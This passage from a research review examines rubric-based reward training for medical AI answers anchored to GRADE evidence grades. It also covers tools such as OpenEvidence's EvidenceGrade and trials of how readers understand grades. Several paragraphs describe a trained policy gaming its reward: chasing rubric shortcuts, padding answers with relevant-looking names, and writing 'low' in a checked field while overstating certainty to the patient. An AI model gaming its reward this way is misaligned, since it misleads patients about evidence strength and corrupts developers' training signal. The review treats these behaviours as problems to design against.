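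The quiz would work well for evidence grades. The question could be "According to this answer, how certain is the evidence that stockings reduce swelling?", with the four GRADE levels and "not stated" as options. This would measure how certain the whole answer makes the evidence sound, regardless of how many hedges it contains.

Negative criteria have mixed results. Gunjal and colleagues found that pitfall criteria made no difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrote each group of criteria as a short description with a failure clause. The clause cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Adding these clauses raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 34.5 to 36.8, a small gain given how much the runs varied. For an evidence grade, a developer could put a claim and its certainty in one group, with a failure clause that cancels the points if the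 answer overstates the certainty. An answer that simply said "Stockings reduce swelling" would then earn nothing for that group but could still earn points for others.

Other researchers change the rubric during training. In *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews the policy's answers, records recurring faults and rewrites the criteria. The trained model scored 36.0 on HealthBench, 3 points higher than with the best competing method. Fan and Yoon also revise criteria during training, and their model scored 3.2 points lower on the hardest HealthBench questions when they kept the wording and weights fixed. Training a new model on the finished rubric gave almost no benefit, perhaps because each revision addressed mistakes the policy was making at the time.

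Revisions need a limit when a criterion contains a published grade. A developer could let the system describe a common overstatement more precisely, but not let it change the grade from "low" to "moderate" just because the policy keeps writing "probably". Fan and Yoon similarly require a revision to preserve the original requirement and to improve the verifier's agreement with stronger judges on answers set aside for testing.

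Yang and colleagues use a simpler method. They drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no shortcut earns points every time. On the hardest HealthBench questions, their 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about 31% with or without this change, but dropping criteria slowed the later decline. Late in training, the model averaged 30.1% when they dropped about half of the criteria and 28.2% when they dropped none. Developers who use this method with evidence grades should drop or keep the penalties for overstatement and understatement together, because keeping only one would reward giving every claim the same grade at that step.

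Models can also learn from a rubric without a verifier. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put the rubric in the prompt of a copy of the model, then train the policy, which can't see the rubric, to predict the words the copy would choose. Scores on medical tests rose by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as verifier. Unlike GRPO, this method could teach a policy to write "may" even if none of its own answers contained the word. It doesn't correct a faulty rubric, though, because the copy follows the rubric as written.

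A database lookup would be the hardest check to game. The policy would put the review, outcome and grade in a separate field, and an ordinary program would compare that grade with the published one. None of the three verifier failures could affect this step, but none of these studies tried it with medical evidence. The closest result comes from *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long texts and gives rubric credit only if the final answer is correct. When *LongTraceRL* gave the credit for wrong answers too, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the policy shifted towards listing names that looked relevant. A guideline-anchored reward could likewise give points for appraisal only if the grade is right.

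A database check wouldn't cover the sentence that the patient reads. A policy could enter "low" in the field that the program checks and still state without qualification that stockings reduce swelling, a mismatch like those Gumus found. A verifier would have to compare the sentence with the field and penalise both overstated and understated certainty.

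## Deployed tools and what their readers understand

Some products already show an evidence grade next to an AI answer. In July 2026, OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, launched EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the published evidence behind an answer. That month, 915,000 verified US clinicians were using OpenEvidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

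### How EvidenceGrade assigns a letter

OpenEvidence (2026) calls EvidenceGrade a new method that builds on GRADE and works in real time. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, described the steps to Fierce Healthcare. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores every paper it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question. American doctors also see letters from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which mean something else:

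| Letter | EvidenceGrade | Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| A | The best study designs achievable for the question | Offer the service |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations | Offer the service |
| C | Weak designs, or stronger ones with several serious limitations | Offer it selectively |
| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms | Discourage it |
| Other | U: no grade can be assigned | I: the evidence is insufficient |

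The two Ds are the easiest to confuse. In EvidenceGrade, a D means there is hardly any evidence, which the Task Force would usually mark with an I. A doctor who reads an EvidenceGrade D as a Task Force D would conclude that experts advise against the treatment.

An A also differs from GRADE's "high" because it can rest on well-run cohort studies or current guidelines with strong recommendations, as well as on randomised trials. Treating a strong recommendation as evidence of certainty could mislead, because guideline panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Oseltamivir for avian influenza, for example, could get an A. A grade of B can cover observational evidence about a treatment, which GRADE raters usually rate as low.

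A single letter for a whole answer would cause a further problem when the answer covers outcomes with different grades, as with flight stockings.

The GRADE Working Group asks anyone who claims to have used GRADE to consider each of its domains explicitly, including publication bias. OpenEvidence claims only to build on the method, and Nadler's list of what the model weighs doesn't include publication bias. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, an article by the competitor iatroX, reports that OpenEvidence has been candid about such compromises. The search may miss studies, especially negative ones, and the system may count the same patients twice when a trial appears both on its own and inside a meta-analysis.

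The argument for accepting these compromises is that they let a tool cover more questions. As OpenEvidence points out, formal reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians ask. A rough grade could be more useful to clinicians than none, if it is right often enough and they know how rough it is.

### What OpenEvidence hasn't disclosed

The accuracy of the letters is unknown. OpenEvidence's launch announcement gave no figures for agreement with human raters, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a validation. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* proposes comparing the letters with Cochrane reviews and with the ratings of trained GRADE reviewers, one outcome at a time. It also proposes testing whether clinicians mistake an A for advice to act, or stop checking sources once they see one. iatroX sells a rival product, but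 the tests it proposes are sensible.

The company also did not disclose, in the announcement or to Fierce Healthcare, whether the grade affects how the answering model writes. Nadler's remark that a model "is trained to weigh" evidence is about the grader. There are at least three possibilities. OpenEvidence might only display the letter, in which case an unqualified "this treatment works" could appear beside a D. It might give the letter to the answering model before the model writes. Or it might use the letter as a reward signal, which would make EvidenceGrade a working example of a reward based on automated grades. Any consistent error in the grader would then affect the wording too, so agreement between the wording and the letter would no longer be evidence that either is correct.

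Outsiders could test whether an answer's wording follows its evidence grade, regardless of how the tool works. They could collect answers with different letter grades, hide the letters, and ask readers how certain each answer makes the evidence sound. If answers with an A and answers with a D sound equally certain, the wording doesn't reflect the grade.

Trip Database, a British search engine for medical evidence, plans to score the strength of the evidence separately from the quality of the answer. Its *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes one score from 1 to 3 for the evidence and another for the answer, which covers whether the conclusions are suitably calibrated. In the published example, a user asks whether 10% salicylic acid in soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The evidence scores 1 because almost none of it is direct. The answer scores 3 because it explains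 the chemical difference and notes the lack of direct comparisons.

This is close to the separation a guideline-anchored reward needs. However, the answer score also covers relevance and faithfulness to the sources, so a developer who trained on it couldn't tell how much of a gain came from better-calibrated wording. Trip Database was still testing the scores in April 2026.

### Tools that retrieve guideline text

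Other tools look up a guideline and let a model answer from it. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built one for 300 guidelines from NICE. They split the guidelines into 10,195 passages and represented each so that it could be matched by keyword and by meaning. The system finds the passages closest to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. In a test with 7,901 queries, the right passage came first 81% of the time and was among the first ten 99.1% of the time.

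They then checked answers to 70 questions for faithfulness, the share of an answer that the source text supports. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% with retrieval and about 35% without it. A correct statement from memory can lack support in a particular passage, so the lower score doesn't mean that most of the answers without retrieval were wrong. Seven clinical experts also rated answers and judged 98.7% of GPT-4.1's to be accurate. On average, each expert found one unsafe response from GPT-4.1 and three from o4-mini.

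A tool can follow a guideline faithfully without correctly stating how certain the evidence is. NICE writes "offer" for its firmer recommendations and "consider" for others, but publishes most of its GRADE ratings in separate evidence reviews. A system that searches only the guidelines can therefore preserve the strength of a recommendation but have no grade to report. A developer could fix this by storing the rating with each passage. The stored copy would also need regular updates. Lewis and colleagues downloaded theirs on one day in July 2025, so without updates it would miss later changes.

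The safest way to preserve a guideline's wording is to copy it. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for University College London Hospital that shows passages from local guidelines word for word. In a test on six short guidelines, the chatbot retrieved all the critical information. A tool that only quotes can't change "consider" to "offer", but it is also unable to explain a passage to a patient.

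Citations alone are a weaker safeguard. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't test whether the references supported the claims. An answer can cite a real but small trial for a claim that the trial is far too weak to justify.

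### Are specialised tools better?

Two comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about specialised medical tools. The first began as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They tested two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models on 500 exam questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 87.7% and 97.0%, UpToDate 75.2% and OpenEvidence 74.3%. The specialised tools came last or tied for last on all seven themes, including responding under uncertainty.

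The journal's *Peer Review File* records strong objections. OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model came first. One reviewer also complained that the study had no assessment of how the tools handled uncertainty. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked an in-house version of GPT at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them:

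| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Their ratings covered correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so clarity explains part of its gap with the general models but probably not all of it. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

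*Nature Medicine* published the paper on 12 June. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because it had earlier refused the researchers' request for access to its system to power an in-house tool. The senior author, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and its disclosures. UpToDate's maker objected that the sample was small and that others couldn't reproduce it.

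The second comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness.

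This study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and, as Spichak notes, paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% finished. Longer answers tended to win on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who had no account with it, but by a smaller margin.

In both studies, the questions came from people who had chosen the kind of tool that won, which may explain some of the disagreement. But on 187 HealthBench questions, the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study also preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points on accuracy, while Vishwanath and colleagues had found it far behind on questions from the same benchmark. The studies used different software versions and scored answers differently. Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between answers, while Vishwanath and colleagues had language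 models apply fixed criteria. Training on one study's scores could therefore produce a rather different model from training on the other's.

Vendors' own comparisons are inconclusive. In Doximity's *Physicians rating AI tools* (2026), physicians picked Doximity's own tool as best in 61% of 1,315 comparisons and OpenEvidence in 26%. OpenEvidence's software has also changed, with three new models released in September, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

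Neither comparison measured stated certainty separately. A physician judging accuracy might prefer "may reduce" to "reduces" when the evidence is weak, but only if they notice the difference and know the evidence grade. The source-quality result gives some reason to doubt that this happened. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, in a part of the study where physicians saw the answers without citations. They must have judged the sources partly from how the prose described them.

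Feng and colleagues released their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers could pick out the questions that a recent Cochrane review covers, mark each answer as too strong, too weak or well matched to the review's evidence grade, and see which answers the physicians preferred. The results would also show whether specialists' preferences could serve as training data for how strongly to word an answer.

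### Do readers understand a grade?

Most trials of how readers understand evidence grades predate today's chatbots. In *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations to health care consumers*, Akl, Maroun and colleagues (2007) gave fewer than 100 members of the public recommendations in different formats. Of those who saw symbols, 74% understood the strength of a recommendation, compared with 14% of those who saw numbers. Letters conveyed the quality of the evidence about as well as symbols did. EvidenceGrade's letters are therefore a reasonable way to show the quality of the evidence, but a number such as "grade 1" would be a poor way to show the strength of a recommendation.

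Explaining the grade in a fuller summary helps readers understand it. Santesso, Rader and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial with more than 140 people in five countries, *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public*. Some read Cochrane's usual plain-language summary, and others read a new format that gave the results and the quality of the evidence in words and numbers. Of those who read the new format, 53% understood the benefits, harms and quality of the evidence, compared with 18% of those who read the usual one. Nearly half of the new format's readers still didn't fully understand them, and a chatbot's answer usually gives the grade much less space.

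### Does a low grade change what people believe?

Readers can understand a grade without being influenced by it. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of grades in two randomised experiments, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. The 2,140 American participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of the virus. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as high or low, and others didn't mention quality.

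People who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less than those who read nothing about quality (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations) and thought eye protection was less effective (0.19). Both effects are small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw no quality rating would show more trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the rating had no effect. The effect on intentions was less consistent, as only one of the two experiments found that the low rating made people less likely to say they would wear eye protection.

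Telling people that the evidence was of high quality made no significant difference compared with saying nothing. Readers seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone warns them. ConRub-Med's scoring penalizes leaving out the certainty less than making an error, but when the evidence is weak, readers may take the omission to mean that it is strong. A reward for health advice should probably score an unqualified claim as if it were labeled high-certainty.

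Schneider and colleagues also warn that an honest low rating of the evidence may discourage people from taking an easy precaution that is still worthwhile. An answer could also state the strength of the recommendation, as GRADE panels do, but researchers would need to test separately whether readers distinguish it from the evidence rating.

How a tool phrases doubt also affects how readers respond. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions and gave most participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

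GRADE's standard wording is impersonal. "The evidence is very uncertain" correctly attributes the doubt to the trials, but readers may pay less attention to it than to "I'm not sure". If so, a developer who rewarded the phrase with more effect on readers would train a model to express doubt about itself when only the evidence is uncertain. "I'm confident that the evidence here is weak" would be worth testing in a future trial, because it might be both accurate and noticeable.

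### When confident advice is wrong

Readers often can't tell good medical advice from bad, so they rely on how an answer is presented. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers from doctors and from a language model. Participants rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow them. The lay readers in Denecke and Gabarron's study did somewhat better, trusting inaccurate answers less.

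Expertise only partly protects readers from errors in a model's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. One group saw correct advice throughout, and the other saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

Extra information on the screen may not prevent this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when images showed what the model had relied on. An evidence grade is easier to read than those images, but it too is a small addition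 to advice that a busy doctor may already have accepted.

All these experiments concern wrong answers, but a claim based on low-certainty evidence may turn out to be true. The right response to such a claim is to accept it tentatively, which is harder to measure than whether someone rejects an error.

AI advice can change what clinicians do. Lewis and colleagues cite a study of more than 39,000 patient visits in Kenya, in which clinicians with a model-based assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. The assistant received summaries of local guidelines, so the study can't separate their effect from the model's. OpenEvidence may have less influence on decisions. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that its answers often reinforced what clinicians had already decided. A low evidence grade would matter most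 in those cases, because it would give a doctor a reason to reconsider before prescribing.

No published trial appears to have tested whether a correctly graded AI answer has that effect. A simple trial could give each reader one of four answers about the flight-stocking evidence. The answers would use either flat wording or wording that matches the grade, each with or without a letter grade for every outcome. Readers would then say how sure they were that stockings prevent clots and reduce swelling, and whether they would buy a pair. Grading works if it lowers readers' confidence about swelling but not about clots. If it lowers both, readers have taken the grade as a general warning. With about 250 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference between two groups as large as the difference in trust that Schneider and colleagues found.
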